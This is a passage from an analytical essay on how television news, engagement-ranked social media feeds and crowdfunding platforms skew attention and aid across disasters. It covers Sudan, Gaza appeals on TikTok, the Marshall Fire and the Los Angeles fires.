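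Television news clearly favoured sudden, visible disasters, but the famous figure of 39,000 food shortage deaths to get the same coverage as one volcano death is little more than a guess at how strongly. It was calculated from statistical estimates rather than observed directly. With severity held equal, a volcano was 64 percentage points more likely than a food shortage to make the news. If each tenfold increase in deaths adds about 14 points, closing that gap takes between four and five tenfold increases, which multiply to roughly 39,000. Small errors in the 64 points therefore cause large errors in the ratio. Moving the food shortage estimate by one standard error, the usual unit of statistical uncertainty, would change the ratio about fivefold, to under 8,000 or over 200,000. The data included only 38 food shortages, of which 3 percent, or one, made the news.

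The networks covered 18 percent of disasters in Europe and in South and Central America, 13 percent in Asia and 4 percent in Africa. Africa got less coverage than Asia because it had more droughts and food shortages, and the difference disappeared once the economists compared similar disasters. The gap with Europe remained. The economists estimated that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to have the same expected coverage. The ratio was 45 when they compared Africa with Europe as a whole, which is why both numbers circulate. A change of one standard error would roughly halve or double the estimate of 45.

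Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that television shifted relief towards volcanoes, earthquakes and Europe and away from epidemics, droughts and Africa, based on the gaps in coverage and the effect of coverage on relief. The table gives reason for caution about this inference, because droughts received American relief more often than earthquakes did, although the networks were about eight times as likely to report an earthquake. Many droughts were so severe that officials acted without prompting from the news. If poor coverage reduced relief, it would have done so mainly for smaller droughts, where an ambassador could plausibly have decided either way.

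The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. This does not support the common worry that audiences tire of disasters, which would predict less coverage of a second disaster soon after the first.

### Coverage in the age of online news

The data end in 2002, when 82 percent of Americans named television as a main source of national and international news. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, studied a much larger collection, 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They measured how much more often foreign outlets mentioned the affected country in the three days after each of 3,769 disasters began.

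Mentions rose by 7.4 percent after an earthquake, 2.9 percent after a technological accident such as a transport crash, 2.1 percent after a wildfire and 1.3 percent after a storm. Fetzer and Garg found no reliable increase for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The preference for earthquakes therefore extends well beyond American television. However, a short window is bound to favour sudden events, because a drought has no clear first day and reports from its third month are not counted.

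In every country's press, coverage rose markedly once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people. Death tolls had a stronger effect when the press's country had close social ties to the country struck. A statistical model predicted that a hypothetical storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh would increase German coverage about as much as one killing 43 in Italy. For the Indian press, it predicted that 45 deaths in Bangladesh would be equivalent to 100 in Italy. Coverage of Bangladesh was therefore lowered more by its distance from the audience than by anything about the country itself.

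Those ratios are close to two, far below the 43 that Eisensee and Strömberg calculated for Asia against Europe. But Eisensee and Strömberg measured whether an American bulletin mentioned a disaster at all, while the lower ratios are for growth in the number of articles, so the gap doesn't show that journalism has become fairer. The model behind the storm examples also explains only about 19 percent of the variation in coverage.

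Wars and long emergencies fall largely outside both studies. The charity CARE (2026) covers them in a yearly list of the ten humanitarian crises with the least media attention. For 2025 it analysed five million online articles about humanitarian emergencies and found that nearly half were about Gaza. The ten least-covered crises, including those in the Central African Republic, Zambia and Honduras, affected around 43 million people. Gaza's share left little coverage for other crises, though this doesn't imply that Gaza received too much attention, since need there was extreme.

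### What aid officials say about the news

If news coverage changes aid decisions, the officials who make them should have noticed. Between April 2019 and September 2020, Scott and colleagues interviewed 30 senior officials from 15 national governments and the European Commission. These 16 donors provided more than 90 percent of the funding for UN appeals in 2020.

Over half the officials said that intense coverage had sometimes led their department to increase emergency aid. Only three called this impossible. The pressure mostly reached them through politicians. Reports on the national evening news prompted letters from the public and questions in parliament, and then the minister wanted to know what the department was doing. One official described a minister who announced a contribution within a couple of hours of an earthquake, before it was clear where the money would go. The officials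 said that international outlets mattered mainly when the national media picked up their stories, and that social media hardly mattered.

This supplies a mechanism that Eisensee and Strömberg could not identify from their data. It also shows that coverage can work this way in a crisis that is not sudden, provided the coverage itself is sudden. In 2017, the UN campaigned about "four famines" in four hungry countries, although only one region of one country was in famine at the time. The label produced a burst of news, and several officials said they had to find money for countries outside their priorities.

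However, emergency reserves are the smaller part of the budget. Most donors allocate 70 to 90 percent of their humanitarian money once a year, and the officials said news had no influence on those decisions. They had months to collect evidence, journalists showed little interest, and ministers found it hard to argue with an allocation based on need. Some officials also protected the emergency budget by paying into the UN's rapid-response fund in advance, so that when a disaster led the news they could tell the minister their money was already helping.

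Many donors went further and treated a lack of coverage as a reason to give more. The European Commission reserved 15 percent of its humanitarian funding for "forgotten" crises, and low media coverage was one of four equally weighted criteria in the index it used to identify them. Almost all the donors referred to this index.

The officials insisted that news coverage did not sway their own annual budgets, but they compensated for neglected crises because they believed it swayed those of other governments. These beliefs cannot both be true of most donors. Nearly all the officials also considered media influence improper, which gave them a motive to play it down. One said that admitting to it on the record would be "career limiting". Their admissions that coverage affected emergency funding are therefore more convincing than their denials that it affected annual budgets.

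Funding figures give some reason to doubt the denials. *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* (Dellmuth and Rost, 2026) reports an analysis of UN appeals from 2000 to 2021. A crisis with 100,000 news articles in a year had, on average, 24 percentage points more of its appeal funded than one with 100. *Why do governments fund some humanitarian appeals but not others?* (Rost and Clarke, 2025) found that media coverage was the most consistent factor in how fully governments funded appeals, ahead of need and strategic interest. A 24-point gap seems unlikely to come from emergency reserves alone.

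But these are associations, so they have the problem that using the Olympics solved. A war that matters to rich countries for strategic reasons attracts both their journalists and their money. In 2025 the best-funded UN plan, for Ukraine, received six times as large a share of its request as the worst-funded, for Honduras. Few people would attribute that difference to the number of articles. Dellmuth and Rost adjusted for several political and social factors, which helps, but no set of adjustments can guarantee that two wars differ only in their press coverage.

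### Sudan

*The world's most neglected displacement crises* (Abu-Hanna, Wanless and colleagues, 2026) ranks the crises that the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation that works with displaced people, considered most neglected in 2025. The council assessed only countries with a severe crisis and more than 200,000 displaced people. It combined four equally weighted scores: the share of requested funding that donors provided, the potential audience of articles about displacement in four languages, the political effort to resolve the crisis, and, for the first time, the number of people displaced.

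Sudan ranked first. War had displaced 13.3 million people within the country or across its borders, and 30.4 million needed aid. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) ranked second, although it did worse than Sudan on two of the other scores. Its appeal was 27 percent funded, compared with 38 percent for Sudan, and it scored 1 out of 30 for political effort, compared with Sudan's 6. All ten countries on the list had "negligible" media reach. Sudan's lead must therefore be due in large part to the new measure, on which its total was more than twice the DRC's. Because the ranking adds funding and coverage together, it cannot show whether one affects the other.

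In April 2025, after a long siege, armed forces massacred people in Zamzam camp. Six months later, they killed thousands in the city of Al Fasher. Perpetrators posted footage of their crimes on social media, and the city's fall made headlines around the world. But Abu-Hanna and colleagues write that the attention faded without bringing much political action, and that by the end of the year donors had provided less than 40 percent of what the appeal requested.

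A "negligible" rating seems odd for the war in Sudan, which made world headlines. The measure relies on search terms about displacement, so it may miss reports about battles and massacres. It also covers a whole year, so a few days of headlines have little effect on the rating. Sudan got brief bursts of coverage, far less than the sustained attention that Gaza received.

Sudan's 38 percent is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that coverage brings money. Donors made deep aid cuts in 2025 and funded about a third of what all UN appeals requested, so Sudan did slightly better than appeals overall. The headlines may have protected it from deeper cuts or made no difference, and we cannot tell which from a single country's total. Sudan also differed from the borderline disasters that Eisensee and Strömberg measured, where an official had to approve a small first payment. Governments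 had long since agreed to help Sudan, but it needed far more money than any ambassador could release, along with a way to deliver it. Outside organisations could not reach the blockaded cities, where local volunteers were the only people still providing help.

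## Appeals from war zones in engagement-ranked feeds

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel kept foreign news organisations out of the territory, so much of what outsiders saw came from the people living there. Many families used TikTok to ask strangers for money to escape to Egypt or to buy food. TIME reported in the war's tenth month that a kilo of sugar, which had cost about $1, was selling for close to $30. In a video from June 2024, a woman holding a baby asked viewers to "press on every single button on the screen and save our lives".

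Many families asked viewers for likes and comments as well as donations, because they believed TikTok would show a video to more people if viewers reacted to it. Some asked for comments of more than nine words.

Volunteers abroad instead disguised appeals as videos on popular topics, or inserted them into clips about something else. Palestinians did the same on Instagram. *Nobody wants Their Doomscroll to be Interrupted* (Begg, 2025) describes a video that showed Queen Camilla and Princess Diana for 22 seconds before cutting to a Palestinian woman who asked for five seconds of the viewer's time. Another began with an artist painting a landscape and switched to a girl of about 11 walking through rubble.

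Of the 16 such videos that Begg collected, 13 featured women or children. Activists Begg interviewed thought this was because Western audiences have less sympathy for Arab men. But the videos came from Begg's own feed, and Instagram supplied more of them as Begg reacted to them, so the collection may reflect which videos Instagram showed as well as who was asking for help.

GoFundMe told TIME that its campaigns for people in Israel and Gaza, which it did not count separately, had raised more than $225 million since the war began. Hundreds of families had reached their targets, according to Operation Olive Branch, a volunteer group that checked and promoted campaigns. But few accounts found a large audience. *«Please don't scroll»* (2026), an essay by Laila Gutknecht for Allegra Laboratory, describes one successful video in which twin brothers asked viewers to post their national flags as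 comments. The video drew a million likes and 400,000 comments. Gutknecht argues that such appeals made families compete over whose suffering seemed worst.

Families without an audience approached online creators for help promoting their appeals. The comedian Erin Hattamer told NewsNation that between 50 and 100 families asked her for help after she began sharing appeals on TikTok. She did not have the time or the "algorithm power" to promote them all, so she asked other creators to take some on.

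It is doubtful that pressing every button helped. Laura Edelson, a researcher at Northeastern University who had tracked posts about the war on TikTok for four months, called the advice "folk beliefs". She told TIME that TikTok's software maximises how long people stay in the app, so reactions matter mainly because they keep viewers on the video for longer. In her view, the software also disfavours political posts and requests for donations. Mohammad Halimy, a displaced 19-year-old, had more success with videos about washing clothes and finding drinking water in a tent camp, some of which drew up to 600,000 views.

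By mid-2024, many families were complaining that their videos reached fewer people. Viewers may have grown tired of the videos, or TikTok may have changed its ranking. Platforms also remove or hide posts that they think break their rules, and Human Rights Watch concluded in 2023 that Meta, which owns Instagram, had systematically suppressed Palestinian content. A family whose views drop cannot tell which of these is the cause.

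### How a feed scores a post

In engagement-based ranking, a statistical model predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, and the software combines these predictions into a score. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments.

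To get a single score, companies commonly multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results, as Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. For a feed that considers only likes and shares:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

Take two invented posts, a plea from a child and an update on a famine. Suppose the company gives a like a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10, because shares bring in more viewers:

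| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's plea | 10% | 2% | (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.30 |
| Famine update | 3% | 0.3% | (1 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.003) = 0.06 |

The plea scores five times as high as the update. Two-thirds of its score comes from shares, though only one viewer in 50 would share it. If the company gave shares the same weight as likes, the plea would score less than four times as high as the update.

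The formula has no term for how hungry anyone is or how many people are starving. If the famine threatened two million people instead of 20,000, the update would score higher only if that made users more likely to react. The child may be in as much danger as anyone in the famine, but the score would be the same if she were in less danger.

A ranking like this doesn't always favour the more moving post. A company that also wants people to stay in the app, as Edelson says TikTok does, might subtract 5 times the chance that a post will make the user close the app. If 5 percent of users would leave after the child's plea and none after the famine update, the plea's score falls by 0.25 to 0.05, just below the update's 0.06, and a funny video could easily beat both. Such a penalty would explain why volunteers hid appeals behind harmless clips, and why Halimy's videos of daily life did better than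 direct requests for money.

### How the gap grows

The model learns to predict what users will do from records of what they did with earlier posts, and the ranking itself affects those records. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and asked them to pick one to three of ten posts that they would like to read more about. Different people saw the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40 percent, although participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was.

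Suppose the child's plea appears first in the feed and the famine update eighth, and that likes and shares fall by as much as the picks did in this experiment. About 1.8 percent of the people who see the update then like it, and about 0.18 percent share it. A model trained on these records would give the update a score of 0.036. The plea's score is now more than eight times as high, although neither post has changed and users are no less interested in the famine.

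Engineers can correct for a post's position, but the posts also differ in how many people see them. Suppose the feed shows the posts in proportion to their original scores, so that 50,000 people see the plea and 10,000 see the update. The plea then collects 1,000 shares and the update about 18. Each share can put the post in front of more people. The next video of a child speaking to the camera may also start with a higher predicted score because it resembles one that did well.

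Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm changes what people produce by rewarding some kinds of content. If families see that appeals by children spread and appeals by men don't, they have a reason to put a child in front of the camera.

### What audits of Twitter and X found

Emotional posts could do well on social media simply because people follow accounts that post them. To separate this from the effect of ranking, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about every tweet, in random order, without saying which feed it came from.

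The tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (the same scale as Cohen's d). The differences for sadness and anxiety were smaller, at 0.22 and 0.23. Among tweets about political or social issues, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranked feed also made readers feel angrier (0.27) and very slightly sadder (0.09).

The audit supports the claim that engagement-based ranking amplifies emotion, but the evidence is strongest for anger. A post blaming one side for a famine might therefore rank higher than a sad post about people starving. The audit covered only two weeks, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

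*Nature* published a larger experiment in April 2026. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. Several hundred also installed software that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. The feeds differed as follows:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
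|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The roughly 58 percent drop in posts from news organisations probably matters most for distant crises, because somebody who relied on X's ranked feed would see far fewer posts from the outlets that send reporters to a famine. But more news would not necessarily draw attention to the worst crises, because the press has its own preferences, as its neglect of Sudan showed. In the data that *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) analyses, Ukraine received about 15 times as many articles per conflict event as Myanmar.

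The ranked feed also affected opinions about the war in Ukraine. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those the researchers moved to the ranked one became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively than those who stayed. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people on the ranked feed had started following new accounts, mostly those of conservative activists, and kept seeing their posts after the switch. A user who started following a family in Gaza could presumably keep seeing its appeals in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

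### Whether people want what they click on

Defenders of engagement-based ranking argue that it gives people what they want. Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Users rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a better news feed. Each participant chose one of three invented users, such as a young activist or a young conservative, decided what that user's feed should prioritize, and ranked posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ordered the same posts by the reactions they had originally received on Facebook. The participants'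 feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top and resembled this engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did.

The result suggests that ranking by engagement can be worse than useless as a guide to what people think a feed should contain. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers excluded people whose clicks matched their stated preferences because they wanted to study the gap, not measure how common it was. Participants were also building feeds for somebody else, and might have made less high-minded choices for themselves.

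Ranking a feed by what users say they want to see might not draw more attention to a famine. Milli and colleagues collected about 20 tweets for each user and built a feed from the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger than Twitter's ranked feed, but also less sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. Many people would rather not read about starving children, so such a feed could hide an appeal as effectively as one based on clicks.

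### Floods in Henan and a new war in Iran

None of these audits looked specifically at appeals for help. The closest study, *Help! Can You Hear Me?* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2022), is about the floods that killed 302 people in the Chinese province of Henan in July 2021. Residents posted requests for rescue and supplies on Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, and labelled them "Henan Rainstorm Mutual Aid". The researchers collected 141,674 posts with this phrase, of which 13,591 were original and the rest reposts.

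Many of the posts were not requests for help, so people in danger had to compete for attention with everyone else who used the label. Among the requests, 5 percent received more than 95 percent of the likes, comments and shares. On average, each of these requests got over 360 times as many reactions as each of the others. Weibo's ranking probably contributed to this gap, because its topic pages favoured posts with many or very recent reactions.

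Some of the features that attracted reactions were related to need. Requests got more reactions when they described the danger and mentioned vulnerable people, and when they followed a standard format or included contact details. Telling the story from a personal point of view also helped, but vouching for the post's authenticity did not. These features reflect how somebody wrote a request, though, and a family with a dying phone battery might not have had time to describe its situation well.

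Reactions are also a poor measure of whether a request led to a rescue. A request needs to reach only one boat crew, and further likes make no difference after that. Users had agreed to delete their posts once help arrived, to make room for others. Because He and colleagues collected the data about seven weeks after the floods, some of the most successful requests must be missing.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a ranked feed promotes appeals from the people in greatest need. To do so, researchers would have to record which appeals the feed showed and separately assess how hungry or endangered each family was. The claim that engagement-based ranking draws attention away from the worst crises is therefore an inference, based on good evidence that these feeds favour posts that provoke reactions and on the assumption that reactions are a poor guide to need. That assumption is plausible,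 especially for people who can't post because they have no internet connection, but the Henan study suggests that reactions and need sometimes coincide.

Attention also moves from one crisis to another for reasons other than ranking. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) studied 645.5 million reposts on Bluesky, where users can choose a chronological feed or one of many alternatives. They followed the same users before and after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026.

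The number of users whose reposts about wars were mainly about Iran grew more than tenfold. Nearly half of those who had concentrated on Ukraine switched directly to Iran. People who had concentrated on Israel and the Palestinians were less likely to switch, and often reposted about both conflicts. The new war also brought in many users who had rarely reposted about wars. Attention partly returned to the older conflicts over the following three months.

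No single engagement-based algorithm controls what Bluesky users see, so much of this shift probably came from the users themselves. A new war can take attention from an old one even when people in the old one need just as much help. But attention to the Palestinians tended to rise with attention to Iran, perhaps because Israel was involved in both conflicts. The study did not track Sudan. Posts about its war would presumably have counted as "other political" content, which lost attention fairly consistently.

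### Feeds with different objectives

Several research teams have replaced engagement with another objective and tested the result on real users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a language model to score posts on X for 19 human values, including caring, wealth and pleasure. Each user could set a weight for each value, from −1 (less of it) to 1 (more of it). The software ranked posts by the weighted sum of their value scores, much as engagement-based ranking does with predicted clicks.

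The researchers mainly measured whether people could recognise the new feeds. In one experiment, 141 users saw X's own ranking beside one that emphasised a value they held strongly, and they correctly identified the new feed 76 percent of the time. In another, 250 users set the weights themselves and were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Among the 47 users who could adjust all 19 values, the new order of posts was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Posts about the welfare of others gained more prominence than posts about success and status, which suggests that some people would choose to see more about other people's troubles if they could. But the language model scored how much concern a post expressed, and a post can express great concern for someone in little danger.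 The software could also only reorder posts that X had already selected for the user, so it could not add a famine update that X had left out.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports a trial on Bluesky, where researchers can build a feed from scratch. In it, 2,000 American users spent eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election on one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. The researchers measured what people saw, what they believed about other users and how much they enjoyed the network.

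Moral outrage and political content were about 37 percent more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 percent more common after it. The feed that reduced the influence of extreme users contained less outrage and toxic content than the engagement-based one, and people enjoyed it more after the election. But the feed people saw did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. If the same is true of giving, showing people different posts might not change how much they donate.

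The university's two descriptions of how the new feed worked differ. According to the press release, it lowered the chance of seeing toxic posts and raised the chance of seeing constructive ones. But Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says that the feed did not judge content and only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement-based ranking tends to amplify. The difference would matter to a volunteer who reposts dozens of appeals a day, because a rule against very active accounts might bury the appeals, while one against toxic posts would not affect them.

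The largest trial was Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, in which 9,386 people used a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- one moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
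- one did the same and moved down insults and outrage;
- one replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- one replaced them with posts that both sides would probably find valuable;
- one added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The trial focused mainly on hostility between supporters of different parties. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, produced a change of about 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side and did not measure giving or concern for people in distant crises.

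In the experiment, participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These changes are small, so a platform may be able to abandon pure engagement-based ranking without losing much of its audience. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

The feed with added news came closest to a need-based feed, because it showed people information they had not asked for and would not normally have seen. It reduced hostility between the parties but did not detectably improve people's knowledge of the news, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the networks. The researchers suggest that negative news may have upset them or displaced posts they valued. Reports of famine would probably be at least as unwelcome, and the trial gives little reason to expect that users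 would learn much from seeing them in the feed.

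## Crowdfunding after wildfires

After an American wildfire, researchers have some of the data they lacked in Gaza for comparing each family's need with what its appeal raised. Public records show which homes burned, and credit bureaus hold data on the residents' finances.

The Marshall Fire destroyed more than 1,000 homes in suburban Boulder County, Colorado, on 30 December 2021. Within a few weeks, GoFundMe campaigns had raised $23 million for the victims, compared with $2 million in grants from the federal disaster agency, FEMA, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Crowdfunding after the Marshall fire overwhelmingly helped wealthy households* (2024). Of the survivors with a campaign, 10 percent received more than $60,000 and 12 percent received less than $5,000. Anthony Cookson and Emily Gallagher, two finance professors who lived nearby, noticed that some of their fairly wealthy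 friends who lost homes had raised very large sums. With Philip Mulder, an insurance researcher, they studied whether this was common.

### Who raised money after the Marshall Fire

Names on GoFundMe are public, so the three researchers could match campaigns to destroyed homes. They examined 975 campaigns. The credit bureau Experian linked the households to credit records, which included their income and financial position before the fire, and removed their names. The researchers could also identify households that had lost a home but had no campaign.

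*Money to Burn*, forthcoming in The Journal of Finance (2026), gives the final results. Higher-income households were 12 percentage points more likely to have a crowdfunding campaign. Their campaigns raised over 25 percent more than those of lower-income households with the same property losses.

News reports give several other figures because the team kept revising the paper. In a 2023 draft, whose abstract Mulder posted online, households with incomes above $100,000 received 40 percent more than those below $50,000. By early 2024 the gap was 28 percent, between households above $150,000 and those below $75,000. In a later draft, which The Intercept (2025) reported, the gap was 25 percent, between households with at least $120,000 and those with less than $78,000. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the income brackets also changed, but richer households received more in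 every version.

The two gaps compound. Suppose that 80 percent of better-off households have a campaign and raise $25,000 each, while 68 percent of poorer households have one and raise $20,000 each. Counting households with no campaign, better-off households average $20,000 and poorer ones $13,600, so the better-off receive 47 percent more on average.

A household's need after a fire is roughly the cost of rebuilding minus its insurance and savings, so low income is only one sign of need. How much insurance a household has depends partly on luck. In *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder (2025) found that most homeowners did not have enough cover to rebuild after a total loss, and that the shortfall varied widely between insurers even for similar customers. A well-paid family with a bad policy could therefore need more help than a poorer family with a good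 one, although the well-paid family would usually have more savings and find it easier to borrow.

Poorer households may also be more likely to lose their homes. *The Distribution and Consequences of Natural Disasters*, which links damage records from over 100 American wildfires to tax data, reports that within the burned areas, homes were more likely to burn if their occupants had lower incomes. People whose homes burned earned less for the next three years, losing a total of 26 percent of a year's income.

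### A moving story or well-off friends

A crowdfunding campaign can do well because its story moves strangers, or because the person in need has many friends with money to spare. Critics of crowdfunding have often focused on the story. Fortune's *Disaster recovery turns to crowdfunding* (2013) quoted a warning that the campaigns with the best marketing often raise more than those with the greatest need. In ABC News' *Relief, 21st-century style*, the sociologist Matthew Wade called crowdfunding sites "markets for sympathy", in which only the most compelling stories hold public attention.

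The Marshall Fire data mostly suggest that campaign results depended more on friends than on the story. These households had all lost a home to the same fire, so their basic stories were similar, but their audiences varied much more. Richer households had more donors, more of them from outside the area, and more friends who promoted the campaign or started it for them. Distant friends are especially useful after a fire because they have not lost their own homes too, as Cookson told NSPR (2024), a Californian public radio station.

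In the early 2024 version of the study, each 10 percent rise in a household's income was associated with six more donations and an increase of $1.56 in the average gift. Suppose a hypothetical campaign receives 200 gifts averaging $115, or $23,000. If this pattern held for each further 10 percent rise, a household with double the income would receive about 244 gifts averaging $126, or nearly $31,000. The extra gifts alone would bring the total to $28,000, so about two-thirds of the difference comes from more gifts and the rest from larger ones.

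When the same person gave to several campaigns, they tended to give more to the higher-income household. The donor's own wealth can't explain this difference, so it is harder to attribute to richer households having richer friends. Better writing might explain it, if richer households had better-written pages. The researchers suggest social pressure as the reason. Campaigns for richer households attract larger gifts to begin with, and someone who sees that others have given $200 may be embarrassed to give $25.

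The story and the network are also hard to separate completely, because a friend who starts a campaign may have both a list of contacts and a talent for writing. Strangers do sometimes give. John Dent, who set up a page for his cousin's family after they lost their home in Altadena, near Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that many of the donors who gave the first $22,000 did not know the family.

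So crowdfunding after this fire favoured richer people mainly because many donors gave to people they knew, which has little to do with emotional salience. Every beneficiary was an identified victim with a sad story. GoFundMe's own research, *How Gen Z is shaping the future of giving online* (2026), similarly describes young adults' giving as rooted in personal relationships and social connections.

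### How a few campaigns take most of the money

Stories probably matter more elsewhere on GoFundMe, where strangers browse appeals for surgery, rent and tuition. For their book *GoFailMe*, the sociologists Lukk and Schneiderhan analysed data from nearly two million campaigns. They found that the top 5 percent of campaigns raised about half of the money, and they estimate that only about 17 percent of American campaigns for health care and emergencies reached their goal.

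Crowdfunding in response to Covid-19 showed a similar pattern. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Do Post-Disaster Crowdfunding Campaigns Exacerbate Social Inequities?* reports that the top 1 percent of 175,000 campaigns received nearly a quarter of the money. Within that top group, campaigns from richer and better-educated areas did best.

Some concentration is reasonable, since a transplant costs more than a set of textbooks. But Lukk and Schneiderhan also blame the site's recommendation software, which they say promotes campaigns that are already succeeding and leaves the rest to be found through searches. That would widen an early lead, much as a high position in a feed does. GoFundMe said that the book was "rife with misconceptions" and that it was constantly improving its product to help more organisers succeed.

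The company charges 2.9 percent plus 30 cents on each donation, so its income depends on how much people give and hardly at all on which campaigns they give to. There is no obvious reason why a system built to increase total donations would direct money to a campaign that donors have ignored.

### The Los Angeles fires

In January 2025, the Eaton and Palisades fires killed 31 people around Los Angeles and destroyed more than 16,000 structures. By the end of the month, donors had given or promised over $650 million, according to Milken Institute's *Generosity After the LA Fires* (2026). Crowdfunding played a far larger part than in earlier disasters. About a month after the fires began, The New York Times' *How GoFundMe Became a $250 Million Lifeline After the L.A. Fires* (2025) put the aid raised through GoFundMe at $250 million. Dwell's *Is GoFundMe the New Insurance?* reports that the platform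 helped raise nearly $235 million for natural disasters in all of 2024, up from $3 million in 2013.

The most detailed data come from Altadena, where the Eaton Fire burned. UCLA LPPI's *What Does It Take to Recover?*, which the university's Latino Policy and Politics Institute published in August 2026, analyses 1,253 campaigns for households there. The median campaign asked for $30,000 and had raised $19,100 by June 2026. Homeowners and tenants compared as follows:

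| | Homeowners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 889 | 364 |
| Home completely destroyed | 93% | 66% |
| Median goal | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Median amount raised | $21,600 | $14,400 |
| Median progress towards the goal | 74% | 72% |
| Reached the goal | 11% | 9% |

The median homeowner's campaign raised 50 percent more than the median tenant's. Before the fire, Altadena's tenants had less than half the income of its homeowners and were more than four times as likely to be poor, so the pattern resembles the one after the Marshall Fire. But the homeowners had lost houses as well as belongings. Because the UCLA researchers did not compare households with equal losses, we can't tell from their figures how much of the gap comes from homeowners having richer friends.

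Equal progress towards the goal also does not show that the money followed need. Organisers chose their own goals, often based partly on what they thought they could raise. A family that needs $60,000 might ask for only $10,000 because its friends are poor. If it raises $7,500, it has reached 75% of its goal but has only 12.5% of what it needs. The funded share of a UN appeal can mislead for the same reason.

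The Altadena sample came from three directories that community groups had made for displaced Black, Latino and Filipino families. It leaves out white households, most Asian ones, and anyone who had no campaign or never got onto a list. In Colorado, having no campaign was a large part of poorer households' disadvantage, which cannot be measured with this sample. The researchers also warn that organisers may have stressed hardships they expected to move donors and left out stigmatised needs.

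GoFundMe's charitable arm, GoFundMe.org, gave about $1,000 to individual fundraisers after the fires. In an abstract for *When Certification Backfires*, Gallagher and Gloria Urrea report that these grants tended to reduce what other people gave. The grants arrived at different times, so they could compare the change in donations to campaigns that had just received one with the change in donations to other campaigns. Later donations fell by about 28 percent after a grant from GoFundMe.org but rose after an equal gift from an ordinary user. Donors seem to have taken the grant as a sign that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

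If every campaign's later donations fell by 28 percent, any household that could otherwise have raised more than about $3,600 after the grant would lose more than the $1,000 it received. The drop was also larger for campaigns by members of minorities, although GoFundMe.org had meant the grants to make the outcome fairer. Gallagher and Urrea suggest that GoFundMe.org give the grants anonymously.

### Money that arrives early

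The strongest argument for GoFundMe is that it gets money to people quickly. By 27 January 2025, people had submitted nearly 112,000 applications to FEMA after the Los Angeles fires, and many were struggling with paperwork, refusals and appeals. In a survey a year after the fires, 69 percent of survivors said their insurers had paid late. Los Angeles also received only $5.7 billion in federal aid, whereas the federal government had delivered tens of billions of dollars within weeks of comparable disasters, according to the Milken Institute's 2025 draft.

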